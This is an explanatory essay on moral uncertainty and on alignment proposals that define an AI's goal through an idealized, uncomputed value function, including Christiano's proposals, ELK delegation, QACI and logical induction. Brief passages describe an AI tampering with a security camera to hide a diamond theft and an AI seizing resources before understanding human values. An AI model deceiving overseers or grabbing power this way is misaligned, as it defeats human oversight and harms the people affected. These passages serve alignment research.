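# Precisely defined value functions and the problem of comparing moral theories

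## Moral uncertainty and the problem of comparing theories

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about what will happen. A shopper may know everything relevant about how a chicken lived and died and still not know whether buying it is wrong. Philosophers who ask how such a person should choose have mostly borrowed a method from the theory of risk. They score every option on each moral theory the person takes seriously, weight each score by the theory's probability, and add up the results. The sum makes sense only if the theories measure value in a common unit, and many philosophers doubt that one exists.

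Some proposals in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) use a single value function instead of a list of moral theories. The function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and the AI system maximizes its expected value, even though nobody has yet computed what the function yields. This may remove the need for the missing common unit for comparing theories, or only move the problem somewhere less visible, depending on what the unit was needed for.

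The question is much older than AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seventeenth-century Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Both rules depend only on probabilities. The modern debate, which resumed in the late twentieth century, is largely about how much worse one option is than another if a given theory is true.

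### Weighing theories by their probability

Jennifer Rose Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) describes a case called "Go Vegan?", in which a diner must choose between eating meat and going vegan. The diner has a credence (degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.01 that animals have moral standing, meaning that their interests count morally in their own right, and 0.99 that they do not. The numbers below are degrees of choiceworthiness, or how strongly each theory favors each option.

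| | Animals have standing (1%) | Animals lack standing (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | −1000 | 3 |
| Go vegan | 0 | 0 |

If animals lack standing, meat is slightly better, perhaps because it tastes good. If they have it, eating meat is a grave wrong.

For ordinary factual uncertainty, the standard rule is to maximize expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a skin complaint with drug A, which will partly cure it, or with drug B or drug C, one of which will cure it completely while the other will kill the patient. She cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure scores 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100, drugs B and C average 0 each and drug A averages 90. She should therefore prescribe A, even though she is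 certain that it is not the best drug.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, carries the same rule over to moral theories. Let cᵢ be the agent's credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of A is

EC(A) = Σᵢ cᵢ · CWᵢ(A),

and MEC is the instruction to pick the option for which this total is highest. (Carr's name for the rule is maximizing expected intertheoretic utility.) For the diner, eating meat comes to 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.99 × 3 = −10 + 2.97 = −7.03. Going vegan comes to 0. On MEC she should go vegan, although she is 99% sure that there is nothing wrong with the meat.

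MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue for treating uncertainty about moral questions like uncertainty about empirical ones, such as medical questions. One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that one of them is true. They reply that the thousandth digit of π is also fixed necessarily, yet someone who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. They also describe a woman who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about the experiences chickens have or about the moral question of what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she would have to settle which kind she had before deciding whether to eat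 chicken, which seems bizarre.

The rule also explains why hedging can be reasonable. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) describes a doctor with one vial of medicine, one human patient and two sick chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving everything to the human scores 100 on both views. Giving everything to the chimpanzees scores 0 on the first view and 200 on the second. Splitting the vial almost cures the human and half cures the chimpanzees, which scores 99 on the first view and 199 on the second. The averages are 100, 100 and 149, so by this rule she should split the vial, even though that isn't the best option on either view.

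### Why the scores lack a fixed unit

The discussion so far takes the numbers as given. A standard construction, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows where such numbers can come from and how much of them is arbitrary. Suppose a theory ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes, and ranks option A above B and B above C. The construction gives A a score of 1 and C a score of 0. B's score is the probability p at which the theory ranks getting B for certain equal to a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If p is 0.8, B scores 0.8, and the gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B. The same method gives every other option its score.

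The theory's ranking determines all of this except the 1 and the 0, which the scorer chose for convenience. Scores of 50 for A and 10 for C would have worked equally well, and B would then have scored 42. In general, if a function CW represents a theory, so does a · CW + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Replacing CW with a · CW + b is a positive affine transformation, the same kind of change that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8, add 32). It preserves the order of the options and the ratios between the gaps in their scores, so it doesn't change what the theory recommends.

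Within one theory the freedom is harmless. Across theories half of it is still harmless. Replace each CWᵢ by aᵢ · CWᵢ + bᵢ and compare two options:

EC(A) − EC(B) = Σᵢ cᵢ · aᵢ · [CWᵢ(A) − CWᵢ(B)].

The constants bᵢ cancel because they enter the totals for A and B with the same weight. Adding 500 to both of the diner's scores in the first column raises each option's total by 5 and leaves the gap at 7.03. The multipliers aᵢ do not cancel. Each one multiplies a credence, so multiplying a theory's scores by ten affects the choice just as a tenfold increase in the odds on that theory would.

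Multiplying the first column of the diner's table by k gives eating meat an expected value of 2.97 − 10k, so the verdict depends on whether k is above or below 0.297.

| Multiplier k | Expected score of eating meat | Verdict on MEC | Credence in animal standing at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −97.03 | Go vegan | 0.03% |
| 1 | −7.03 | Go vegan | 0.3% |
| 0.297 | 0 | Tie | 1% |
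| 0.1 | 1.97 | Eat meat | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.87 | Eat meat | 23% |

Each row describes the same two theories, with the same rankings of every option and every gamble. The rows differ only in the exchange rate, the number that converts one theory's unit of value into the other's. MEC needs an exchange rate, but neither theory provides one. An intertheoretic comparison is a claim that would provide one, at least roughly. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives an example about population. Total utilitarianism gives us reasons to bring new people into existence, and a rival view gives priority to people who exist anyway. The comparison is that the first view's reasons for creating people can outweigh the second view's reasons for helping someone already alive.

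(MEC also needs each theory to deliver numbers of some kind, which many do not. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, without grading murder as ten times as wrong as lying. For theories that merely rank options, philosophers have proposed voting rules.)

### The case against a common unit

James Hudson raised the difficulty in "Subjectivization in Ethics" (1989). Someone might be unsure whether the good is pleasure, measured in hedons, or self-realization, measured in what Hudson called "reals". Neither theory determines how many hedons equal one real, because hedonism gives self-realization no value in itself and the rival theory gives pleasure none. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* uses a similar pair, happiness and virtue, and likens averaging across two such theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees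 Celsius.

Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, generalized the complaint. Gracely argued that ethical frameworks describe the moral world so differently that comparing how strongly two of them support or oppose an act is "intrinsically invalid". Gracely advised acting on whichever system is most defensible, which means the diner would eat the meat. Later writers call this rule My Favorite Theory.

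The objection that Gracely's fallback of following the most probable theory is reckless, because it lets a 51% chance of a trivial wrong outweigh a 49% chance of an atrocity, assumes that the stakes are larger on one theory than on the other, which Gracely denies. MacAskill and colleagues offer a better objection that doesn't rely on this assumption. They imagine a woman with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Following her favorite theory, she would kill. She then learns that what she had been calling utilitarianism is two slightly different doctrines, and she gives each 30%. Her favorite is now the theory that forbids killing, so the verdict reverses, even though both versions of utilitarianism still favor killing and her total credence in them is still 60%. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended a refined version of the rule with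 Olle Torpman in 2014, gave it up in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on every theory the agent takes seriously, than another series open to her. These are serious problems for Gracely's fallback, but they don't provide an exchange rate between theories.

Brian Hedden argues in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016) that the rate is missing even between closely related theories. He considers an agent who is certain that only happiness matters but unsure whether to rank worlds by total or average happiness. She can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If the average is now x, the total would rise by 6 billion times x and the average would fall by x/2. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, MEC favors the larger population unless she is more than 99.9999999916%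 confident that the average is what matters, a result Hedden calls crazy.

The obvious repair is to multiply the average view's scores by a large number. With a multiplier of 12 billion, the two views balance exactly in this case. But if the population rises only to 13 billion, again with the average halved, the same multiplier gives the average view twelve times as much at stake as the total view. If the population rises to 600 billion instead, the total view has 49 times as much at stake. Which view has more at stake depends on the population because the stakes grow with population on the total view but not on the average view. Hedden is troubled that the multiplier has to set the point where this changes, and nothing in either theory favors one multiplier over another.

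Economists face a similar problem when they compare utility between people. A person's preferences, like a theory's ranking, fix a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so we cannot tell from preferences alone whether a concert ticket is worth more to Ann than to Bob. Adding up utilities across people requires an exchange rate between them. Hedden thinks people are easier to compare than theories, because people share a biology. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar neural activity, it is reasonable to treat their suffering as about equal. Theories have no nervous systems to compare, so one might look instead at how much blame each theory attaches to an act. But two theories can differ about blame for reasons unrelated to how bad the act is; for example, one may imply that blame requires a kind of free will nobody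 has.

### Judgments that seem to compare theories

The main reply starts from the fact that people make such comparisons all the time and seem to understand one another. For example, they might say that killing animals is a far more serious wrong if animals have rights in the way humans do than if they do not, or that the duty to give to charity is much stronger if the philosopher Peter Singer is right about what the rich owe the poor. They might also say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. MacAskill and colleagues take sentences like these as evidence that at least some exchange rates make sense. They say the argument from the free multiplier proves too much, because if it were sound, it would rule out all comparisons between theories, including these, which look perfectly good.

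A sceptic could read the sentences as claims about rank alone. Laura may only have moved corporate theft down her list, from somewhere near jaywalking to somewhere near assault, and ranks on a list need no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues respond that ranks would not explain our judgement about another case. Suppose a conscientious person is fairly unsure about animal rights and thinks that ordering the factory-farmed chicken is probably slightly better than skipping it. It still seems right for her to skip it, because her reasoning takes into account how much better or worse each option might be, as well as how they rank. That is a fair point, though it will not persuade someone who lacks the intuition, and Hedden reports having few firm intuitions about what morally uncertain people ought to do.

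The reply is most convincing where two views differ on a single issue. In the example of the doctor with the chimpanzees, a full cure for the human patient is worth 100 on both of her views, and that shared value puts the two columns on a common scale. One can read "Go Vegan?" the same way, as two views that agree about human affairs, one of which adds a claim about animals. If the pleasure of the meal is worth the same 3 points on both views, then −1000 measures how bad eating meat is relative to that pleasure and can't be scaled down arbitrarily. This reading is natural, but others are possible. MacAskill and colleagues concede a similar ambiguity between utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off. Prioritarianism could match utilitarianism on benefits to the well-off and give more weight to the badly off, or match it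 on benefits to the badly off and give less weight to everyone else.

The evidence is weaker for theories with less in common. In response to Hudson's example of pleasure and self-realization, MacAskill and colleagues offer Rebecca, who gives each account of the good life equal credence. She can choose a life of vast pleasure, a life of perfect self-realization, or a middle path that gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. She should take the middle path, which shows that she does not treat either good as negligible next to the other. This looks like a comparison between hedons and reals, but it barely constrains the exchange rate between them. If each sacrifice takes away 1% of the relevant good, MEC favors the middle path at any rate between 1/99 and 99, and the highest rate in that range is almost ten thousand times the lowest. The diner needs to know the rate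 much more precisely, because the verdict in that case flips when the rate falls to about a third of its stated value.

### Existence, knowledge and authority

The dispute runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*Does an exchange rate exist?* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what could make it true that four deaths on classical utilitarianism are worse, or less bad, than one forbidden killing on an absolutist theory, given that at least one of the two theories is false. Hudson and Gracely answer that nothing could. MacAskill and colleagues think that something sometimes makes such a comparison true. Their critics may accept this for theories that share values and deny it for the rest.

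*Can anyone know the rate?* A rate might exist even if no one can know it. Suppose two moral theories rank every option and every gamble identically, but everything matters twice as much on the second. If rates are real, these are different theories, and an agent's choices can depend on how she divides her credence between them. Yet it is hard to think of evidence that would favor one over the other, since they agree on every case. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, treats this as a problem of justification and argues that it remains even if the agent spreads her credence over moral hypotheses too small to count as theories.

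*Does the rate carry moral authority?* Suppose the diner stipulates that one unit in the first column equals one unit in the second. She now has a rate and knows what it is, but it would be strange for her to give up meat because of it, when she could as easily have stipulated a tenth and ordered the steak. A rate has authority only if there is a reason to act on it beyond the fact that somebody picked it. Hedden tentatively goes further and suggests that no important sense of "ought" depends on a person's uncertainty about fundamental moral matters, in which case no rate could have this kind of authority. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally and suspects that animal welfare might matter. They conclude that she should order the risotto. That may be right, but the risotto is at least as good on every view she takes seriously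 and better on one, so it wins whatever the rate is. The case supports the idea that moral uncertainty bears on choice, but it doesn't give authority to any particular rate.

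## Value functions that are defined but not yet computed

Let N be the digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place of π. Like the digit in the one-dollar bet, N is fixed but unknown, and its expected value is 4.5 for someone who thinks all ten digits are equally likely. Uncertainty about N is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a fully specified computation or definition yields.

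A value function can also be definite but unknown. The designer can define it by referring to the conclusion an idealized process of reflection would reach, instead of listing what matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy indirect normativity. Below, V is the value function, and the defining process is the hypothetical deliberation or computation whose output the definition refers to. Like N, V has a definite value even if nobody computes it. Questions the designer couldn't answer, such as whether total or average happiness matters, become questions about what V yields, and she never writes down an exchange rate between the possible answers.

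### A person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) worked out an early definition of this kind in detail. He claimed that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously specified a precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not offer his definition as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

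The definition has two ingredients, H and T. H is a mathematical model of one particular person. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes H as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data researchers would collect about that person. Nobody has to find this system or understand how it works. T is an idealized computer with no limit on its memory or running time. It could be specified by the mathematical definition of a Turing machine or by a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.

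In the hypothetical, H works at a terminal connected to T. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Christiano described what might happen next. H would probably first create a pleasant environment to work in, and then a community of collaborators, who could be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating whole worlds like Earth. The group would take as long as it liked to work out what should be done. H would eventually return an output, which is V.

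With an unlimited computer, H might accidentally start a program that never stops, and so never return anything. The definition could prevent this by cutting off any program that runs for more than, say, a million years, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run arbitrarily long computations on purpose. No general method can tell a very long computation from an endless one, so one participant in the discussion suggested letting T consult a hypothetical oracle that always can.

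Readers disagreed about what kind of output H returns. *Superintelligence 21* describes the virtual human as reporting a value function. A participant in the LessWrong discussion understood the proposal as a function that takes a description of the universe and returns a number between 0 and 1. Christiano described something simpler in the same discussion, writing that the process "outputs a number, which the AI aims to control". This number takes no input, so it is a constant, like N.

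An AI could control a constant because H's group can use T to simulate the AI and its surroundings, see how things turn out, and choose the number accordingly. The AI's actions and the number are then linked, roughly as two identical calculators display the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An agent that recognizes the link can reason that the constant will be high if it acts well and low if it acts badly. This is very different from the textbook picture of choice, in which a known function maps each action to its result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists the lack of such a function among the obstacles to formalizing good reasoning for agents that are part of the world they act on.

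Christiano saw an advantage in using a single number, because the deliberators could steer the AI's behavior in detail, for example by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent. Another participant doubted that a single real number could express everything relevant to comparing the AI's options. That doubt seems reasonable. If the deliberators have to grade what the AI does, they still have to supply most of the theory of how to grade it.

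Other objections were about H. The first person has to set up a society of emulations, keep it productive and prevent everyone's values from drifting, including their own, which one critic thought far too hard for one person. Small early choices about the environment could also change the conclusions reached much later. Christiano added that a person who discovered an infinitely powerful computer would realize that the situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another participant asked what would happen if the correct values were partly selfish, since the simulated people might then direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans who built it. In all these cases V still has a definite value, but it may not be the one the designer hoped for.

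### Scoring actions instead of worlds

Besides a value for each possible world, an agent needs probabilities for those worlds and an account of what it means to suppose that it takes one action or another. Philosophers disagree about that account, as they do about ethics. In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano proposed moving these questions into the defining process too.

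He starts with a function U whose input is a possible world w. U(w) is how good he would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The usual instruction would be to choose the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w) given a, which leaves the phrase "given a" in need of interpretation. So he defines a second function:

U′(a) = how good he would judge the action a to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

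The agent takes the action with the highest expected U′(a). The score already reflects whatever he would have concluded about probabilities, causation or the supposition of actions.

Christiano admits that this feels like a bit of a cheat but argues that it isn't, because the practical problem remains. A capable AI still has to work out which actions the reflective judge would favor, which is about as hard as working out which actions have good consequences. The advantage is that nobody commits in advance to a definition that might be wrong.

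With this change, the defining process must also understand the consequences of actions. Christiano thinks it only has to be as wise as the AI itself. If an action has a hidden benefit, and the AI cannot foresee that the judge would like the action for that reason, the benefit could not have guided the AI's choice. He is less sure that maximizing a score for actions can replace pursuing a goal about the world, because the internal parts of an advanced AI might work well together only if they all serve such a goal.

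He also described a simpler relative, the approval-directed agent. Such an agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give each action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh would think good, even where better moves exist. Nobody has computed Hugh's opinion after long consideration either, but it is much closer to everyday experience than the verdict of a civilization inside T.

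### A chain of future people

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) replaced H with a chain of future people, but their main subject is how to train an AI to report what it knows. In their example, an AI guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans tamper with the camera, so the predicted video shows the diamond in place when a thief has it. The AI's predictions depend on the tampering, so in some sense it has the information, and the problem is to train it to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there.

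Suppose researchers solve that problem, at least for questions ordinary people can understand. It still won't do simply to ask the AI how good a plan's consequences are. The plan might lead to an alien form of life, for example, and judging whether that life has moral value might require concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore build the value function up in stages:

1. A person today evaluates only what happens to her over the next 24 hours, using the AI's answers about it.
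2. She uses those evaluations to pick the people she would most like to delegate to, from the possible futures the AI is considering. Her default choice is herself in the near future.
3. Those people pick their own delegates in the same way, and so on many times over.
4. The later delegates have learned enough to judge the long-run consequences that the first person could not, and she defers to them.

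Each link in this chain produces a choice of person. Only after many links does anyone evaluate the far future.

Christiano gave two reasons for moving away from the 2012 version. First, an AI might become able to gain power in the world while still being unable to reason about an abstraction like H and T. Second, H would be a person in a situation unlike any real one, and might reach bad conclusions or simply different ones. The newer version relies on predictions about people living ordinary lives under the AI's protection, and an AI that plans well should be good at making such predictions.

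A critic pointed out that the chain may still run through futures that the AI considers very unlikely, where it has no particular reason to predict well. Christiano replied that the delegates should be very similar to the people who will really exist. But the chain is supposed to end with people who understand things that nobody now understands. As these people become less like us, their judgment may become more useful, but it also becomes harder to predict.

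### QACI

The most explicit construction is QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed at Orthogonal, an alignment research organization. In QACI, someone receives a computer file containing a question, works for some time, and saves another file containing an answer. V depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question.

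The definition has to identify that event using only mathematics. Leake and Persson begin with a probability distribution over all computable universes. They add three strings of data to locate the event: the question file and two large collections of observations, one recorded before the question file and the other between the question file and the AI's launch. To find a string in a candidate universe, the construction uses pairs of programs. One program extracts the string from the state of the universe, and the other replaces it with a different string of the same length. Simple, fast pairs get more weight.

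The construction then replaces the question file with a new one, which might read "return a good scoring of actions", and follows the universe forward to find the answer. A valid answer must carry a signature computed from both the question and the answer, so an unrelated file is very unlikely to count as an answer.

The answer is a piece of text in a formal mathematical language, and it must define a function that gives every available action a score. It can also use the question-asking procedure, so someone who runs out of time could return an expression that sends further questions. A short working period could therefore lead to a very long deliberation.

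Many combinations of universe and location fit the data to some degree, and they can yield different scoring functions. Leake and Persson combine these functions by averaging or perhaps by a bargaining procedure, and the choice affects which function's scale prevails. The AI then looks for an action with a high expected score and outputs it, acting only once. Leake and Persson considered having the answer define a utility function over worlds but decided that this probably wouldn't help.

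The proposals return different kinds of output, and only some of them limit its size.

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2012 | Data about one person and the definition of an unlimited computer | One number | 0 to 1 in a participant's summary; no range in Christiano's comments |
| Christiano, action scoring | An action | A number for that action | Any real number |
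| Christiano and colleagues, delegation | The AI's answers about people's possible futures | Choices of delegates, then an evaluation of outcomes | No range in the four-stage outline |
| Leake and Persson, QACI | A question file and two collections of observations | A function scoring every action, from which the AI picks one action | 0 to 1 |

### Lists of candidate utility functions

There is an older and simpler way to build an AI that is unsure what to value. The designer writes down several utility functions and tells the AI how the probability of each depends on facts about the world. An agent of this kind evaluates an action a by

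EV(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) · Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | w) · Uᵢ(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds and Uᵢ over the candidates. The researcher Daniel Dewey proposed a value learner along these lines. It has an advantage over a system that simply pursues praise. If a person calls an action "friendly", the value learner treats the word as a clue about something else that it cares about, so tricking the person into repeating the word would only make the clue less useful.

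Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, gives the deliberately odd example of an agent for whom eating cake is worth €8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 in worlds where he did not, so the agent has a motive to study history. If it is 95% confident that Oswald did it, cake has an expected value of 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = €8.10.

The calculation works because the designer wrote both numbers in euros. Suppose the alternative to cake is a sandwich worth €9 in every world. The agent then prefers cake as long as its credence in Oswald's guilt is below 50%. If the designer had written €20 instead of €10, the agent would prefer cake at any credence below about 92%. No historical evidence bears on which number she should have written. She is setting the arbitrary multiplier from the diner's table by hand, and she has to do the same for every pair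 of candidates on the list, whether they concern cake or the relative importance of pleasure and self-realization.

Yudkowsky adds that this counts as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could settle it. Suppose the correct utility function is U₁ if a coin in a sealed box landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails, and explosives then destroyed the box. An agent that can never learn the result behaves exactly as if it were certain of the single function 0.5 · U₁ + 0.5 · U₂. The probabilities are then fixed weights, and each function's influence on the agent depends on the scale the designer gave that function.

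A standard worry about Dewey's approach is that the designer might leave the right candidate off her list. With V she doesn't write a list, so this can't happen. An agent maximizing V may still find it useful to form hypotheses about what the defining process would return. The numbers in those hypotheses are predictions, so they can be mistaken in a way that a designer's stipulated €8 can't. V is harder to learn about than the Kennedy assassination, because evidence about it has to come mostly from reasoning, and no physical computer could run the whole process.

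### Estimating a number without computing it

Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of ignorance, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. An ideal reasoner would already give the correct value of N a probability of 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory for reasoners with limited time. The reasoner gives each mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1, which acts as its credence, and revises the prices day by day as it proves more theorems. The theory requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. The reasoner therefore can't keep overlooking a pattern that a fast program could spot, because some trader could exploit the pattern to make such profits.

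They extend this from sentences to quantities. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, whether or not anyone knows which. They work with variables that provably lie between 0 and 1. For such a variable X, the expectation with precision k is

E(X) = (1/k) · [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + … + P(X > (k−1)/k)].

Suppose X is V, and k is 4. The agent is certain that V is above 0, and has credences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 that it is above 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Its expectation is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65. The agent reaches this figure without having run the process that defines V, and it needs no opinion about V's exact value. With only four thresholds the method can overstate V by up to a quarter, so k increases every day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these expectations converge, and that in the long run the expectation of a weighted sum matches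 the weighted sum of the expectations, as in ordinary probability.

The fixed range makes the method straightforward, because a finite set of evenly spaced thresholds covers the interval from 0 to 1. Any other interval with known ends can be rescaled to fit. With no upper limit, a very small credence in an enormous value could dominate the estimate, so Christiano's action scores would need a bound or a different treatment. A definition can also deal with the endless program from the 2012 proposal by setting V to 0 if H never returns a number in the permitted range. V then provably has exactly one value between 0 and 1, even if nobody can ever tell whether this rule applies.

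If a value function scores actions, the agent can estimate each action's score and compare the results. The 2012 proposal defines a single number instead, which is harder to use because the agent has to estimate the same constant supposing that it takes one action, and then supposing that it takes another. How to make sense of such suppositions is an unsolved problem.

These results show that expectations about uncomputed quantities can be coherent, but not that a real AI would have good expectations about V, since the guarantees concern the long run and the algorithm in the paper is far too slow to use. In 2012, Christiano gave an informal argument for optimism. People can't calculate V either, but they have well-founded beliefs about it, for example that torturing humans would score badly. If the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will reach the same belief.

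A critic in the LessWrong discussion answered by imagining that the data about H's brain were replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but from which they can't feasibly be recovered. V would still be well defined, and the people who wrote the definition would still know that torture would score badly, but the AI could not learn this by studying the definition. So people's ability to reason about V doesn't guarantee that the AI can. Christiano replied that the AI could use people's models of one another, or ask them. The critic wondered what it would ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

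The critic's point about the definition is correct, but the reply has become stronger since 2012. Language models learn that people condemn torture by training on text, without brain data. An AI must still connect that knowledge to the formal symbol V by recognizing that H stands for a person much like the ones it has read about.

An AI that starts out with poor estimates of V might also do damage while it improves them. Computing power would help it learn about V, and more resources would be useful for almost anything V might favor. Participants in the discussion worried that it might consume the universe to run the calculation, or seize resources before it understood that people mattered. Others replied that an AI capable of taking over the world could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. This reply assumes that the AI would already understand V fairly well.

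### Current use

As of late 2026, no AI developer is known to have given a system any of these definitions as its goal. Christiano wrote in 2012 that nobody would want to run an AI with the values he laid out; he stated them precisely so that objections could be precise too. The 2021 proposal needs a way to elicit an AI's knowledge that works even in the worst case, and no published training method is known to achieve that. Leake and Persson leave parts of QACI open, including the rule for combining scoring functions, and they assume the existence of a program that takes a scoring function and finds a good action.

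That last assumption is where these proposals differ most from current practice. Developers shape the behavior of language models by training them on examples, written guidelines and feedback, and a trained model has no place to insert a formula for V. The closest method in common use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. This resembles Arthur's pursuit of Hugh's approval, except that the ratings come from people who may spend a few minutes on each output and have less information about it than the model has.

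## Why the expected value of a single function needs no exchange rate

Suppose an AI system's goal is to take whichever option V scores highest, and nobody has computed V. For each option a, the system can list the numbers that V might assign to a and give each number a probability. The expected value of a is then

E[V(a)] = Σ_v v · P(V(a) = v),

where v ranges over the numbers on the list. The system takes the option with the highest total.

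The formula for MEC looks similar, but it has one term for each moral theory, in that theory's own unit. This formula instead has one term for each number the function might return, so there are no theories' units to convert. Christiano relies on this in his essay on Arbital, where he expects an AI that is unsure what idealized reflection would conclude to "behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty".

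*Logical Induction* (2016) gives the example of a quantity that equals 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. (The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2.) Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture has an expectation of 0.9 for this quantity. Two mathematicians might base their credences on theories of the primes that have nothing in common. A third who trusted both could still average their estimates, because both are estimates of the same number.

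If V scores outcomes instead of options, the system may also be unsure which outcome w an option will lead to. Both kinds of uncertainty then enter one sum:

E[V | a] = Σ_w P(w | a) · Σ_v v · P(V(w) = v | w).

### Rescaling the function and rescaling one hypothesis

Suppose the system must choose between plan A, which leads to a very large population, and plan B, which leads to a smaller and happier one. It assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two hypotheses about V. The first two rows of the table give the plans' scores under each hypothesis, and the other rows change those scores in two ways.

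| | First hypothesis (60%) | Second hypothesis (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Plan B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Plan A, every score × 100, plus 20 | 70 | 40 | 58 |
| Plan B, every score × 100, plus 20 | 60 | 90 | 72 |
| Plan A, second hypothesis × 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.308 |
| Plan B, second hypothesis × 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.268 |

Plan B wins at first, and it still wins after someone multiplies every score by 100 and adds 20. This holds in general. For any positive number k and any number m,

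E[k · V(a) + m] = Σ_v (k · v + m) · P(V(a) = v) = k · E[V(a)] + m,

because the probabilities add up to 1. The gap between two options becomes k times as large, and m drops out of it, so whichever option was ahead stays ahead. In the formula for MEC, each theory had its own multiplier. Here there is only one function, so there is only one multiplier, and it changes every hypothesis at once.

In the last two rows, only the second hypothesis has changed, and plan A wins. The original hypothesis was that V gives plan B a score of 0.7, and the new one is that V gives it 0.07. These are incompatible claims about the output of one definition, and anyone who could run the defining process could check whether either is true. In the diner's problem, by contrast, the multiplier described the same two theories in different numbers.

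The system doesn't even need complete hypotheses. It can calculate plan A's expected value from just A's 60% chance of scoring 0.5 and 40% chance of scoring 0.2. To compare A with plan B, it can ignore which of A's scores goes with which of B's, because the expected difference between two scores always equals the difference between the expected scores. A moral theory, by contrast, is like a whole column of the table, since it evaluates all the options together.

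The argument works only if the expected value is finite. If the system assigns a probability of 1/2 to a score of 2, 1/4 to a score of 4, 1/8 to a score of 8 and so on forever, each term adds 1 and the sum is infinite. This can't happen if all scores lie between 0 and 1.

V's numbers must also be suitable for averaging. Suppose plan C is certain to score 0.5, while plan D has an even chance of scoring 0.8 or 0.1. Plan C has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.45. If the defining process had returned the squares of these numbers, the outcomes would keep the same order, but plan D would have the higher average, 0.325 to 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that an outcome twice as choiceworthy need not have twice the utility. A process that grades outcomes by how good they are, without considering risk, might therefore return numbers that lead the system to take too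 many risks or too few.

### De dicto value

In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*, the paper that contains the diner's case, Carr takes the same approach to people who are unsure about morality itself. The approach depends on the difference between thinking about a particular thing and thinking about whatever fits a description. A detective can believe that the murderer is left-handed without suspecting anyone in particular. Philosophers call such a belief *de dicto*. If the detective is 75% confident that the murderer is 180 cm tall and 25% confident that the murderer is 160 cm tall, the murderer's expected height is 175 cm. She may have two suspects in mind, but she is estimating the height of one person.

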